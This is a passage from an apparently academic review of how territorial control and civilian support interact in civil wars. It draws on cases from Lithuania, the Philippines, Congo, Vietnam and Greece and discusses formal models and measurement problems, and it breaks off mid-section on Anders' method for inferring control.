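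Lithuanians suffered even more for helping anti-Soviet partisans after the Second World War. The partisans came to villages at night to make their own appeals, but the Soviet Union had reoccupied the country and was far stronger. According to *Cold War Lithuania* (2007), fighters in Lithuania and neighbouring regions recognised that they could not win completely. They still fought on for years. In *Resistance and Rebellion*, the political scientist Roger Petersen attributes this largely to organisations that many Lithuanian communities formed to help the partisans, and he traces the resistance back to the first Soviet occupation of 1940–1941.

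The Soviet authorities deported tens of thousands of people to Siberia, and only one in eight returned. Some villages disappeared. The authorities displayed the bodies of dead partisans in town squares, where hidden agents watched passers-by for the reaction of a mother or brother. They also infiltrated partisan units and offered amnesties. From 1948 they combined the collectivisation of farms with deportation. According to *Resistance and Rebellion*, this removed much of the partisans' support in the villages.

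The Soviet state's removal of so many villagers suggests that its rule was not turning them into reliable collaborators. The removals alone are too simple a test of the theory, however, because the state wanted to collectivise farming anyway, and its soldiers did not fully control villages that partisans could enter after dark. Some of the food that partisans received at night must also have come from people who were afraid of them. The case does show fairly clearly that support can keep a hopeless rebellion alive. It did not win the partisans lasting control of the country, and a ruler willing to empty villages eventually defeated them.

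Petersen's explanation also depends on organisation, not only on dislike of the Soviets. People in many places must have hated the occupation, but he gives particular weight to the places where they had organised.

### Kinship and rebel control in the Philippines

Rubin's study of the Philippines is the most systematic test of the argument that villagers' ability to act together helps rebels where the state is absent and keeps them away where the state provides services. Rubin reasons that villagers who can act together are more useful to rebels but also harder to satisfy, so they accept rebels who offer little only where even minimal rebel government is an improvement.

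#### Measuring organisation and control

Rubin infers a village's capacity for collective action from marriages between families, because that capacity can't be observed directly. A government census of 2008–2010 recorded the full names of household heads. Filipinos carry two family names, so each full name shows a marriage between two families. Shared surnames are unusually good evidence of kinship in the Philippines because in 1849 the Spanish governor ordered local officials to give each family in a municipality its own surname.

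Rubin used these names to draw a network for each village, with families as points and marriages as the links between them. An algorithm sorted the families into clans. A statistic called modularity compares the number of links inside clans with the number expected if the same links were placed at random, so it is high when clans rarely marry each other. Rubin reversed the sign and called the result "bridging", so a high score means many marriages between clans. The idea is that such marriages build trust, and that a family with relatives in two rival clans can settle quarrels between them.

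The data on control came from the intelligence service of the Philippine armed forces, which rated villages each year from 2011 to 2014 as unaffected, threatened, less influenced or influenced. It based the ratings on the presence of communist political committees, estimates of fighters and firearms, and reports from local contacts. Rubin counted a village as under rebel control if it was rated "less influenced" or "influenced" in any of the four years. Outside Manila and the Muslim autonomous region, about 4 percent of villages (1,568 of 37,852) met this standard.

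The main analysis covers 12,472 villages in 569 poor municipalities where the census had tried to reach every household. Leaving out the error terms, the model is:

log-odds of control = aⱼ + τB + ρG + κ(B × G) + controls

Here B is the village's bridging score, G is a 2005 rating of the municipal government's performance, and aⱼ is the municipality's baseline. The control variables are the number of families, poverty, rough terrain, and distance to dense forest and to the provincial capital. One extra unit of bridging changes the log-odds by τ + κG. Rubin's theory predicts that κ is negative, so cohesion helps the rebels less as local government improves, and keeps them out once government is good enough.

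#### The size of the result

In a simpler version without the interaction, a village with a bridging score one standard deviation higher had 15.1 percent higher odds of rebel control in a given year (95 percent confidence interval 6 to 24.9 percent). The absolute increase is small because rebels controlled only 2.27 percent of village-years in the sample, and raising those odds by 15.1 percent gives about 2.6 percent.

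The effect also varied roughly as the theory predicts. When Rubin divided villages into quarters by the quality of local government, more bridging went with more rebel control in the two worst-governed quarters, and the relationship was flat or negative in the other two. It was steepest in the second-worst quarter, however, although a simple version of the theory predicts that it would be steepest in the worst. The relationship was consistently positive on the neglected southern island of Mindanao but mostly absent or negative near Manila and Cebu. Over time, it went from positive in 2011 and 2012 to negative across most of the range by 2014, as the government extended services into remote areas.

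Over the same four years, the share of villages under rebel control fell from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. Marriage networks cannot have changed much in that time, so something else drove the decline, quite possibly the army and the expanding state.

#### Threats to the result

The most serious problem is timing. The census recorded families in 2008–2010, but the NPA had reached much of eastern Mindanao by the late 1970s or the 1980s. Earlier rebel rule could have produced the networks that appear to explain later rebel rule. If government supporters fled a village for good, the families who stayed might be more closely related. Living through violence together can also strengthen a community. Rubin replies that displaced families usually return to protect their land and that marriage customs change slowly. Both points are plausible, but there is no pre-insurgency census to test them.

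Another difficulty is that the control ratings partly measure how civilians behave. A village could be rated higher for having communist mass organisations, which may be easier to form in a cohesive village. Intelligence officers also raised a village's rating when its residents refused to talk to them, so a close-knit village that simply distrusted soldiers might look more rebel-held than it was. Cohesion would then be correlated with recorded control even if it had no effect on where the NPA could operate.

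Bridging scores also ranged from 1.43 standard deviations below the mean to 10.64 above it, so a few unusual villages may have had a large influence on the estimates. The results still held when Rubin compared villages within the same province, and when the networks included only poor households across a much larger sample.

Cohesion might also attract rebels because it makes coercion easier. If everyone in a village listens to the same few elders, a group can control the rest by threatening those elders. Rubin couldn't distinguish this from willing cooperation statistically, so he turned to interviews with local experts, mostly elders, in 75 randomly chosen villages in three provinces of eastern Mindanao. Some described such threats, but Rubin judged that the interviews overall supported bargaining as the better explanation, and that local organisation had both shaped the NPA's arrival and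 been shaped by it. Some respondents said they were former NPA fighters who had given up the struggle peacefully when their community decided to change sides.

These interviews are useful but not very strong evidence. The research team found respondents through municipal officials, and most of them lived in the centre of the village, away from the outskirts where the NPA usually operated. Many seemed anxious to avoid sounding supportive of the rebels. They were describing events from decades earlier, and some were children at the time.

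Even if the result is correct, it concerns the ability to organise and doesn't measure what villagers thought of communism. Cohesion was associated with rebel control in some places and with its absence in others, so it can't be used as a measure of sympathy. The study gives reason to think that civilians influence who rules them, which an account based only on soldiers and terrain would miss, but it doesn't show that the rebels ruled where people already sympathised with them.

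### Votes cast before the war

The last election before the fighting is often the best available record of civilians' sympathies. A later occupation cannot have changed those votes, as it can change answers to wartime surveys. If places that voted for a party later come under its army's control, that control did not cause the votes, although something like poverty or remoteness may have caused both.

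Votes should predict best when the war is fought over the issue on which people have just voted. In December 1918 Sinn Féin, which wanted an independent republic, won most of Ireland's parliamentary seats, and the war against British rule began the next month. Republicans then ran their own courts in much of the country while British forces were still there. The election was a good guide to where people would cooperate with a republican government, but a poor one to military control, since the IRA held almost no territory in the ordinary sense.

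Kalyvas found that prewar politics was a poor guide to who held which areas in the first months of the Spanish Civil War, outside Catalonia and the Basque Country. Yet Spain seems to meet the same conditions, since the left and right that fought the election of February 1936 were at war by July. Votes can predict control only if voters can affect who takes it, and a garrison that joined the coup could seize a left-wing town whose voters had no comparable force.

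In *Rivalry and Revenge* (2010), the political scientist Laia Balcells showed that killings of civilians behind the lines in the Spanish Civil War were more common where left and right had been evenly matched in prewar elections. An even split does little to predict which army will take a town, but it gives local partisans many rivals and a reason to want them removed.

Elections can also show an armed group whom to attack. In *Electing Displacement* (2011), Abbey Steele studied the Colombian town of Apartadó, where local elections had revealed which neighbourhoods backed the Patriotic Union, a left-wing party with roots in the guerrilla movement. Paramilitaries used this kind of information to drive out the party's supporters, which left them ruling a population with few left-wing voters. Without the earlier election results, a researcher might conclude that the town had already been friendly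 to the paramilitaries when they arrived.

Prewar votes are therefore most informative when the parties became the warring sides, little time has passed and few people have moved. Even then, the fair comparison is between places equally exposed to force. In the northern Greek villages where distance from the occupiers' base predicted enlistment so well, prewar politics seemed to matter among those at the same distance. A researcher who compared left-wing mountain villages with right-wing garrison towns would attribute some of the garrisons' effect to loyalty.

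### Groups that follow the money

Rebels also need income, and they may go where there is something to tax. In 2010, the NPA raised about $890,000 of its roughly $2.15 million in the Davao region, according to Philippine military estimates that Rubin cites. Davao was also one of the regions where the group was most active. The money may have attracted the NPA, or the NPA may have collected more because it was strong there.

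The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra used changes in mineral prices to separate support from control in eastern Congo. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, a mineral used in its components, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold prices rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset. Congolese villagers' opinions of nearby armed groups had nothing to do with either change.

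Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, a study that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2020, reconstructed the histories of 239 villages and 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. Surveyors spent a week in each village, trained local history specialists and checked their accounts against private interviews with households. The main regression is:

Yⱼₜ = αⱼ + βₜ + γ_c(Cⱼ × coltan priceₜ) + γ_g(Gⱼ × gold priceₜ) + error

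Y records what armed groups did in place j in year t, such as setting up a monopoly of violence. C and G mark places with coltan and gold, and the prices are logarithms of US prices, which local fighters could hardly influence. αⱼ removes anything constant about a place, including long-standing loyalty, and βₜ removes shocks that hit the whole region in a year. The coefficients therefore show whether armed groups changed their behaviour more in mineral areas than elsewhere when prices rose.

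Doubling the coltan price raised an index of armed rule at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations. The index combined taxes on output, entry fees, a monopoly of violence and the provision of security. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, from which traders flew the mineral out. Gold is easy to hide, so armed groups could not tax it well at the mine. They instead moved into the villages where miners' families spent the money, and doubling the gold price raised a similar index there by 0.33 standard deviations. The militarily strongest groups tended to hold the most profitable places.

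A boom could also have created a kind of support for armed groups, since miners with valuable output have more to lose to thieves and might want an armed protector. The groups did provide protection. But village self-defence militias account for only 18 percent of the 615 recorded episodes of armed rule, and the only ones that appeared to respond to the coltan price were those that the RCD, a large rebel group with outside ties, had created for itself.

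Villagers' judgements also suggest that armed groups did not rule mostly where they were welcome. Households said they had seen the ruler as legitimate in 75 percent of episodes under village militias and 69 percent under units of the Congolese army, which often taxed illegally for private gain. The figure was only 20 percent for regional militias and 17 percent for groups tied to foreign or outside ethnic interests, and these two kinds of group account for 56 percent of all episodes.

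| Ruler | Share of episodes | Seen as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Village militia | 18% | 75% |
| Congolese army units | 26% | 69% |
| Regional militia | 19% | 20% |
| External armed groups | 37% | 17% |

The interviews took place between 2012 and 2015, often long after the events, and people may have spoken more kindly of the army because it was still around. The figures also describe opinion during or after a group's rule, so they can't show what villagers thought before the group arrived. They still fit neither theory well, because most of these groups gained control without being seen as legitimate, and holding control did not change that view.

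The coltan result may not apply to every insurgency. A group funded by a mine needs a road, an airstrip and enough guns to keep rivals away, and it can operate even if local people dislike it. Guerrillas who depend on villagers for rice and warnings have to care much more about what those villagers will do.

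## Models in which control and support cause each other

Control and support may affect each other. If they do, a simple comparison of villages can be very misleading, as some short algebra shows.

### Two equations and a misleading slope

Let S be a village's support for an armed group and C the group's control there, each measured as a distance from the average village:

S = βC + u

C = γS + v

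Here β is the effect of control on support, and γ is the effect of support on control. Everything else that moves support, such as old loyalties, goes into u. Everything else that moves control, such as terrain or the number of troops nearby, goes into v. Suppose that u and v are independent, so that there is no confounder, and that they vary equally from village to village. Suppose also that βγ is less than 1, so that the feedback between support and control dies out. Solving the two equations gives:

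S = (u + βv)/(1 − βγ)

C = (v + γu)/(1 − βγ)

Support and control now each depend on both u and v. If the army once burned a village, the insurgents may have more support there and, through γ, more control, even if their control has never affected support there.

A researcher who plots support against control and fits a straight line gets a slope equal to the covariance of S and C divided by the variance of C. The covariance is proportional to β + γ and the variance to 1 + γ², and the other terms cancel:

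slope = (β + γ)/(1 + γ²)

| Effect of control on support (β) | Effect of support on control (γ) | Slope the researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

When β is 0.3 and γ is 0.5, the slope is 0.8/1.25, or 0.64, which is more than twice the true effect of control. If control has no effect at all, the slope is still 0.4. It is positive even in the last row, where control drives people away. The researcher would also find 0.64 if all the influence ran from control to support, so they can't infer the direction from the slope. Surveying more villages would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

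Comparing the variances of support and control would distinguish the two cases only if we knew that u and v vary equally, which we don't. If they do, support varies more than control when β is 0.64 and γ is 0, and less than control when β is 0.3 and γ is 0.5. The data provide three numbers (two variances and a covariance), but the equations have four unknowns (β, γ and the variances of u and v).

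The size of the slope's error depends on what mostly determines who rules. If v varies nine times as much as u, the slope is 0.35, close to the true 0.3. If u varies nine times as much as v, the slope is 1.48, almost five times the true value. If Kalyvas is right that terrain and military strength mostly determine control, simple comparisons of villages are not far wrong, but those comparisons can't show whether he is right.

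The remedy is a change in control unconnected with local opinion, which is what researchers look for in natural experiments. If v rises by 1 while u stays the same, control rises by 1.18 rather than 1 because of the feedback, and support rises by 0.35. Dividing the rise in support by the rise in control gives 0.3, which is β.

### How much control it takes to stop defection

The two equations also assume that an extra unit of control has the same effect everywhere. That is unlikely if people are responding to the danger of being caught, since a small increase in danger may have no effect until the danger is high enough to change their decision.

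Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, turn Kalyvas's theory into a game in which a civilian decides whether to pass information to an armed group's rival. The group, which may be the government or the insurgents, holds the civilian's village with control α, a number between 0 and 1. The civilian gains r if the attempt succeeds. The attempt also alerts the group, which finds a suspect and decides whether to kill that person. The suspect is the real informer with probability α, because a group with more control gets better information.

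An informer who is killed gets −1. If the group kills somebody else, the informer survives and gets r, while the group loses s from the leak and a further c for killing an innocent person.

For a civilian who expects the group to kill, the expected value of defecting is (1 − α)r − α. Staying loyal is worth 0. The civilian therefore defects unless

α > r/(1 + r)

A person with r = 1 has a threshold of 0.5, and a person with r = 3 has a threshold of 0.75. In a village where α is 0.6, the first person keeps quiet and the second informs. Control therefore outweighs a person's preference only above a level that depends on that preference.

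These values of r describe very committed people. Death counts as −1, so someone with r = 1 values helping the rival as much as staying alive. For someone with r = 0.1, the threshold is only 0.09, which seems to suggest that even weak control would deter most people from helping the rival.

But the formula applies only if the group is willing to kill. In the model, it kills only when α exceeds c/(s + c), because a group with weaker control is too likely to kill the wrong person. With s = 0.4 and c = 0.25, that level is 0.38. Below it, nobody faces punishment, and even people who care little about the rival inform. The threshold is therefore 0.38 for everyone with r below c/s, here 0.625, and depends on preferences only for more committed people, whose r is higher.

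For those people, there is also a middle range, between c/(s + c) and r/(1 + r), where they inform and the group kills suspects. This reproduces Kalyvas's prediction that an armed group kills civilians selectively where its control is strong but incomplete.

The reward r covers more than political sympathy. Kikuta and colleagues follow Kalyvas in letting it include hope of gain, private grudges and blackmail by the rival. Kalyvas thinks control produces collaboration in seven ways, and the game includes only two of them, coercion and monitoring. Its civilians may stop helping the rival but never start helping the ruler, so the model explains why civilians stay silent better than why they volunteer.

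Another reason for caution is that the game assumes that armed groups use violence only to deter defection and that each local conflict has two sides. Kalyvas's own review of later research lists both among the assumptions of his theory that new studies give grounds to relax.

It also treats r as fixed, although killing an innocent villager could make the neighbours keener to help the other side. If r rose from 1 to 3, control of 0.6 would no longer be enough to keep them quiet. Zhukov (2013) models this kind of reaction by having support spread through a population like a disease. Civilians can "bandwagon" with the side most able to hurt them or "balance" against it. When combatants know how civilians will respond, civilians always do better by balancing, and combatants do better by not punishing them. When combatants can't observe the choice, balancing breaks down and violence depends on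 the local balance of power. A ruler's violence may therefore bring obedience in one village and resistance in another, depending partly on whether the armed groups can see what civilians choose.

### When armed groups bargain over a village

In the game so far, the group's level of control is given. Kikuta and colleagues then let two armed groups bargain over it, borrowing from the political scientist James Fearon's theory of war as a failure to reach a deal.

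Armed groups make such deals. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, government militia ruled by day while the Vietcong collected taxes at night, and each side observed limits because the other could retaliate. In Bosnia, United Nations troops intercepted a call in which the Muslim and Serb commanders in Mostar discussed what the Serbs would charge to shell the Croats. In data on Africa from 2019 to 2023, 34 percent of transfers of territory were non-violent. Some of these must have been retreats rather than negotiated deals, but in the model a retreat by a side that expects to lose also counts as a bargain.

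The bargaining begins when a rival arrives in a village that another group holds. The holder proposes to keep a share x of the control. If the rival accepts, α equals x. If the rival refuses, they fight, each side suffers a loss, and the holder wins complete control with probability q and otherwise loses it all. The civilians then decide whether to inform, as before, but the advantage s now passes from the holder to the rival whenever an informer succeeds.

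#### A worked example

Kikuta and colleagues illustrate the model with s = 0.4, r = 2 and fighting that reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If c is 0.25, a holder with an 80 percent chance of winning a battle keeps a share of 0.82, which the rival accepts, and the civilians stay quiet. A holder with a 20 percent chance keeps only 0.38, and its civilians inform on it because it knows too little to punish them.

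In one case between these, the holder would win with probability 0.65, and the rival can expect a payoff of 0.39 from fighting. If the holder asks for two-thirds of the control, the rival accepts, because the remaining third and the benefit from informers are together worth 0.47. If the holder asks for slightly more, its control passes the threshold at which civilians stop informing. The rival's share is then worth only 0.33, so it fights.

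The most the holder can get by agreement is therefore two-thirds, which is also the threshold r/(1 + r) when r is 2. The holder expects 0.45 from this deal and 0.41 from a battle, so the two groups share the village.

The general formula gives the same answer. In the published solution, the agreed share is

x = (τ + s + c)/(1 + s + c)

where τ is the holder's expected payoff from sharing the village and killing suspected informers. In this range of the military balance, τ = (r − c − s)/(1 + r). Adding s + c gives r(1 + s + c)/(1 + r), and dividing by 1 + s + c leaves r/(1 + r). The costs cancel. Within this range, the civilians' loyalty alone sets the share of control.

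The groups fight when a deal is worth less to the holder than a battle. If c rises from 0.25 to 0.5, for example because foreign governments punish the killing of innocents more severely, sharing the village is worth only 0.37 to the holder, who then attacks. Protecting civilians from reprisals can therefore lead to more battles.

#### How loyalty changes the deal

Keeping the holder's chance of victory at 0.65 and c at 0.25, we can vary only the civilians' reward for helping the rival:

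| Reward for helping the rival (r) | What the groups do | Holder's control | What civilians do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share | 0.61 | Stay quiet |
| 1.7 | Fight | 1 or 0 | Depends on who wins |
| 2 | Share | 0.67 | Inform for the rival |
| 2.4 | Share | 0.71 | Inform for the rival |
| 3 | Share | 0.72 | Inform for the rival |

Support affects control here in the opposite direction from the usual support-first argument. The more civilians favour the rival, the larger the share the holder keeps. The rival accepts less control because it still has its informers, and the more committed they are, the more control the holder can have before they stop informing. Once r passes about 2.6, further increases have no effect, because the rival would rather fight than give up more.

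In any one of the shared villages in the table, more control can only reduce defection. But informing is most common in the shared villages where the holder has the most control, so someone who compared only these villages might conclude that control causes defection. When people's sympathies help decide who controls what, such a comparison can get even the sign of the effect wrong.

I don't expect to find this exact pattern in a real war, because it depends on several simplifications. In the model, the holder makes the rival a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, every battle is decisive, and the rival never has to worry about defectors on its own side.

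The most important simplification is that civilians have no influence on q, the holder's chance of winning a battle. The argument that support creates control rests largely on that influence, because an army that receives good tips should win more often. Kikuta and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the game, so that civilians act first and can affect the battle, but they don't solve that version. By contrast, in the model in *Civilian Self-Defense Militias in Civil War* (2018), by Estancona, Bird and colleagues, rebels who win over local people may shift power away from the government. Governments arm village militias to prevent this, even though the militias may weaken the government's own control.

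#### The ceasefire in Sri Lanka

The bargaining model's main historical example is Sri Lanka. In February 2002 the government signed a ceasefire with the Tamil Tigers, an insurgent group fighting for a separate state, and let the group's members visit government-held areas. In August 2005 Tiger gunmen shot the foreign minister, Lakshman Kadirgamar, from a neighbouring house. The neighbour's gardener had helped them film the minister's home and copy a key. The government arrested Tamils in large numbers, including 97 after one woman carried out a suicide bombing in April 2006. Full-scale war resumed in August 2006 and ended in May 2009 with the government in complete control.

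This fits the idea that a deal can fail because partial control is too costly to maintain. But the gardener had reportedly been threatened with "drastic consequences" if he refused, so his help is poor evidence of loyalty to the Tigers. The government also had a simpler reason to fight, because in 2004 the Tigers had split and the Indian Ocean tsunami had hit their strongholds. Kikuta and colleagues reply that nearly two years passed before the war resumed. That objection is weak, because electing new leaders and preparing an offensive may take two years.

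### Why partly controlled places may look too violent

The same model implies that a simple regression of violence against civilians on control overstates the effect of incomplete control. Kalyvas predicted that incomplete control leads armed groups to kill suspected defectors. In the bargaining model, however, a group settles for incomplete control mainly where it expects such killing to work better than a battle, and groups kill more where killing works well. Places under incomplete control would therefore be unusually violent even if incomplete control itself had little effect.

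Kikuta and colleagues tested how much this could matter by re-analysing Kalyvas and Kocher's 2009 study of Vietnam, which covered 12,532 hamlets each month from July to December 1969. Because they had no measure of how well violence worked, they asked how strong a hidden factor of this kind would have to be to undermine the result, using the estimated difference for evenly contested hamlets as a benchmark. If the hidden factor predicted killings at least as strongly as contested control did, one could no longer be confident that the Vietcong killed most where their control was strong but incomplete.

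They think a factor that strong is a real possibility, and it may be. But the exercise can't show that one existed, only that the original result would not hold if one did.

The result also concerns killings, not collaboration, so it cannot be used to estimate how far simple comparisons overstate the effect of control on people's willingness to help a ruler. It still matters for research on both, because an event that changes control by making one army stronger also changes how well violence works, and so may affect civilians in ways other than through control.

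### When people watch their neighbours

In the models so far, each civilian decides alone. But as Wood found in El Salvador, some people decide whether to take part based on how many others they expect to, so a small change in control can cause a large change in behaviour.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), defines a person's threshold as the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot stops after one broken window, although the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual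 dispositions from aggregate outcomes."

Chance alone can produce such differences. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 gathered at random from a large city with this same even spread of thresholds, about 51 percent of them would end up with one rioter or none. Two villages whose people came from the same population could likewise behave very differently.

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, applied similar reasoning to people who hide their political views. Each person has a private preference x, between 0 for the government and 1 for the opposition, and expects a share E of the public to side with the opposition. The person sides with the opposition when

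F(E) + N(x) > f(1 − E) + N(1 − x)

F is the social reward, net of punishments, for being known to support the opposition, and f is the same for the government. Each grows as its side becomes more popular. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when people say what they really think. Control can affect F and f, since an armed group with more men in a village can do more to reward its supporters and punish its opponents. A change in F or f can change what people say in public even if every x stays the same.

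#### A village of ten

Suppose the army spends some nights in a village and leaves it to the insurgents on others. Ten villagers are deciding whether to help the army openly, for example by joining its militia. Each has a fixed reluctance, which reflects private preferences and fear of the insurgents. A villager joins when

nights the army is present, out of ten + number of other villagers who have joined ≥ reluctance

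Let the ten reluctance scores be 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 16 and 16.

If the army is there five nights in ten, the villager with a score of 5 joins. The total for the others is then 6, which isn't enough for any of them to join, so the militia has one member. If the army stays a sixth night, the first villager joins and the total for the rest becomes 7. That brings in the second villager, which raises the total to 8 and brings in two more. With four members the total is 10, and the next four join, but the last two don't. The extra night increases the militia from one member to eight without changing anyone's preferences.

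The change can also outlast its cause. Suppose the army goes back to coming five nights in ten. Each of the eight members still sees seven others, so the total is 12, and nobody has a reason to leave. The militia lasts until the army comes only two nights in ten, and then collapses completely.

| Nights the army is present | Members while its presence grows to six nights | Members while its presence then shrinks |
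|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |

If the army is present five nights in ten, the same ten villagers may supply one militiaman or eight, depending on what happened earlier. A researcher who compared two such villages, one with eight militiamen and the other with one, might conclude that the first was loyal and the second hostile.

The example is weaker evidence for the control-first claim than it may seem. If all ten villagers had become slightly fonder of the army, so that each score fell by one point, the militia would also have grown from one to eight without the extra night. Someone who saw only the militia grow could not tell whether the army had stayed an extra night or the villagers had become fonder of it. The effect of control can also depend on whether a single moderately willing person is still there. If the villager with a score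 of 7 had fled before the army's sixth night, the militia would have stopped at one.

Once the army's control has produced a militia, this collaboration may in turn help maintain control. Eight men who guard the village and report strangers could let the army hold it with fewer troops, and the militia might then survive even if the army came less often.

These models best describe open acts of support. Secret informing need not spread in this way, because people cannot follow an example they don't see. Villagers may also misjudge how many of their neighbours have really changed sides, especially if some joined under threat.

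Kuran developed his model to explain sudden revolutions, such as the fall of the Shah of Iran in January 1979. In a study 16 months earlier, the CIA had judged the Shah's position very secure. Kuran left long civil wars aside, though he thought a refined version of the model could cover them. Applying it to them is difficult mainly because people's thresholds are hidden until they act. Almost any sudden change of sides fits some set of thresholds, so the model is hard to test unless researchers learn what people privately think before control changes.

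## How researchers measure territorial control

Testing these models requires measuring how much control an armed group has in a place. Researchers can't observe control directly, so they infer it from where soldiers are stationed, what witnesses remember or what kinds of attack take place. Some of these signs depend on civilians' help, so a measure that uses them will be correlated with support even if control has no effect on support.

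This measurement problem is separate from the possibility that support may cause control. If informers help an army drive out guerrillas, the army's control has increased, and a good measure should show it. The measure is flawed if a village's rating rises just because it has informers, while the guerrillas come and go as before.

### Five zones in the Argolid

Kalyvas coded control himself in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, using interviews, judicial archives and secondary sources to reconstruct the civil war in each village. Archives alone would not have been enough because, according to *Appendix A* of his book, much civil war violence goes unrecorded, and several Greek archives were closed or in poor condition. *Appendix B* lists 61 villages, including two towns and most hamlets with more than 200 people. It also includes villages from elsewhere in Greece as a check.

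Kalyvas placed each village on a five-step scale, with three contested zones between full control by one side and full control by the other. His main evidence was armed presence. *Social Control in Civil Wars* quotes his claim that "rule presupposes a constant and credible armed presence". Armed presence is a sensible basis for studying support because a garrison is there whether or not the villagers support it.

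Measuring control separately from support is harder when distinguishing full control from predominant control, because the coder has to know whether the rival still had people inside the village. In Greece, these people were often civilians. A member of a rebel local committee told Kalyvas, "If arrests took place, this meant that we were the denouncers." A coder who treats an active committee as a sign of rebel control is using collaboration as evidence of control. Witnesses may also confuse support with control. Someone who remembers a village as communist decades later may be recalling its politics, its wartime rulers or both.

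### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The United States collected far more data in Vietnam, where its Hamlet Evaluation System produced monthly records for hamlets across South Vietnam from January 1967 to January 1974. The US National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023) reproduces the system's definitions and questionnaire.

In the first version, an American adviser in each district graded every hamlet from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on 18 indicators. Nine covered security, and nine covered development, including schools, clinics and the local economy. The total determined the hamlet's letter grade. Hamlets under Vietcong control received no score.

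| Grade | Total score | What the official definitions said about civilians |
|---|---|---|
| A | 81–90 | Generally pro-government |
| B | 63–80 | Generally pro-government, with a working informant system in urban areas |
| C | 45–62 | Generally pro-government, with informants giving the hamlet chief useful information |
| D | 27–44 | Not active in support of the government, though more people volunteer information |
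| E | 18–26 | Not active in support of the government |
| VC | None | Willingly support the Vietcong |

These definitions make it almost impossible to use the early grades as evidence that control produces support. An adviser who followed the definitions had no proper grade for a hamlet whose people hated the Vietcong but could not resist them.

The development scores caused another problem, because two hamlets with identical garrisons could receive different grades if one had a better school. The manual gives the example of a hamlet with three As, four Bs and two Cs for security, and two Cs, four Ds and three Es for development. Its security scores add up to 37 and its development scores to 17, and the total of 54 makes it a C. Its average of 4.1 on security alone would have earned it a B.

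#### Who answered, and what they knew

A contractor compared the advisers' reports for April 1967 with the views of residents, hamlet chiefs and its own observers, and found that the advisers were not applying a single standard. In a revised system, whose data begin in July 1969, advisers answered more factual questions and a computer turned the answers into grades, using rules based on experts' judgements. In January 1971 the Defense Department gave more weight to political factors, such as the Vietcong's local organisation. Vietnamese officials took over the reporting after the American advisers left in 1972. So a hamlet's grade could change in early 1971 because of the new weights, or after 1972 because different people were answering the questions.

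The revised questionnaire includes some evidence about how reliable its answers are. Advisers recorded whether any American had visited the hamlet that month, and whether their information came from the hamlet itself or from village or district level. They also noted whether the Vietnamese district chief disagreed with them and, if so, whether he was more optimistic or more pessimistic. Researchers can use these answers to check whether a result holds in the hamlets that advisers knew best.

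#### Civilian help inside the ratings

Some questions are about physical control, such as whether enemy forces held the hamlet and whether government forces patrolled its approaches after dark. Others are about what residents did. Advisers estimated how many households had a member in enemy service, how many had someone in the government's village militia, and how many had taken part in enemy-organised activities "by coercion or otherwise". These answers measure collaboration directly, although the last combines willing and unwilling help.

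The bias can also run the other way. The best possible answer about the Vietcong's local organisation was that none was "known or suspected", so a hamlet whose residents told the army nothing might look free of the Vietcong. Philippine intelligence officers, by contrast, rated rebel influence higher in villages where residents refused to talk.

The security rating avoids some of these problems. It leaves out schools and the Vietcong's political organisation, but it includes how active the village militia was. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, used the hamlet data to study violence against civilians. A third-party script that appears to clean their replication data, *clean-kocher.R*, takes its measure of control from the field that NARA lists as the security rating. Including militia activity matters less in a study of killings than in a study of why civilians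 joined the militia, where the rating would partly measure the outcome it was used to explain.

American planners also used hamlet scores in choosing where to bomb, which later gave researchers a natural experiment.

### Inferring control from rebel tactics

Few wars have data like Vietnam's. In the working paper *Territorial control in civil wars* (2019; final version 2020), Anders estimates control from public records of violence. She theorizes that rebels fight the army openly where they are strong and turn to terrorism where the government is strong. She expects little violence of any kind where either side has full control.

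She divides a country into hexagonal cells about 28 km across and gives each recorded attack a weight that falls with its distance d, in kilometres, from the centre of the cell:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(0.35d − 7))

An attack 20 km away counts half as much as one nearby, and attacks beyond about 28 km don't count. A similar formula gives older attacks less weight and excludes those more than about four months old. Anders then classifies each cell in each month by its mix of violence, adjusting for how common each kind was nationally.

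| State of control | Most likely observation |
|---|---|
| Full rebel control | Little or no violence |
| Contested, rebels stronger | More conventional fighting than terrorism |
| Evenly contested | Similar amounts of both |
| Contested, government stronger | More terrorism than conventional fighting |
| Full government control | Little or no violence |

Anders estimates control with a hidden Markov model, which treats it as an unseen state that changes from month to month with fixed probabilities. She assumes that each state produces its most likely observation 60 percent of the time. An algorithm then finds the sequence of states that best fits the whole record of violence. Anders had no detailed data for estimating the probabilities of change, so she adapted them from the changes that Kalyvas had observed in the Greek Civil War.

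#### What happens to a quiet place

The borrowed probabilities matter most in places without violence, where rebel and government rule produce the same observations. A cell under full government control has a 37.5 percent chance of staying that way for another month, compared with 25 percent for a cell under full rebel control. Each further quiet month multiplies the probability of unbroken government control by 0.225 (0.375 × 0.6) and that of unbroken rebel control by 0.15 (0.25 × 0.6).

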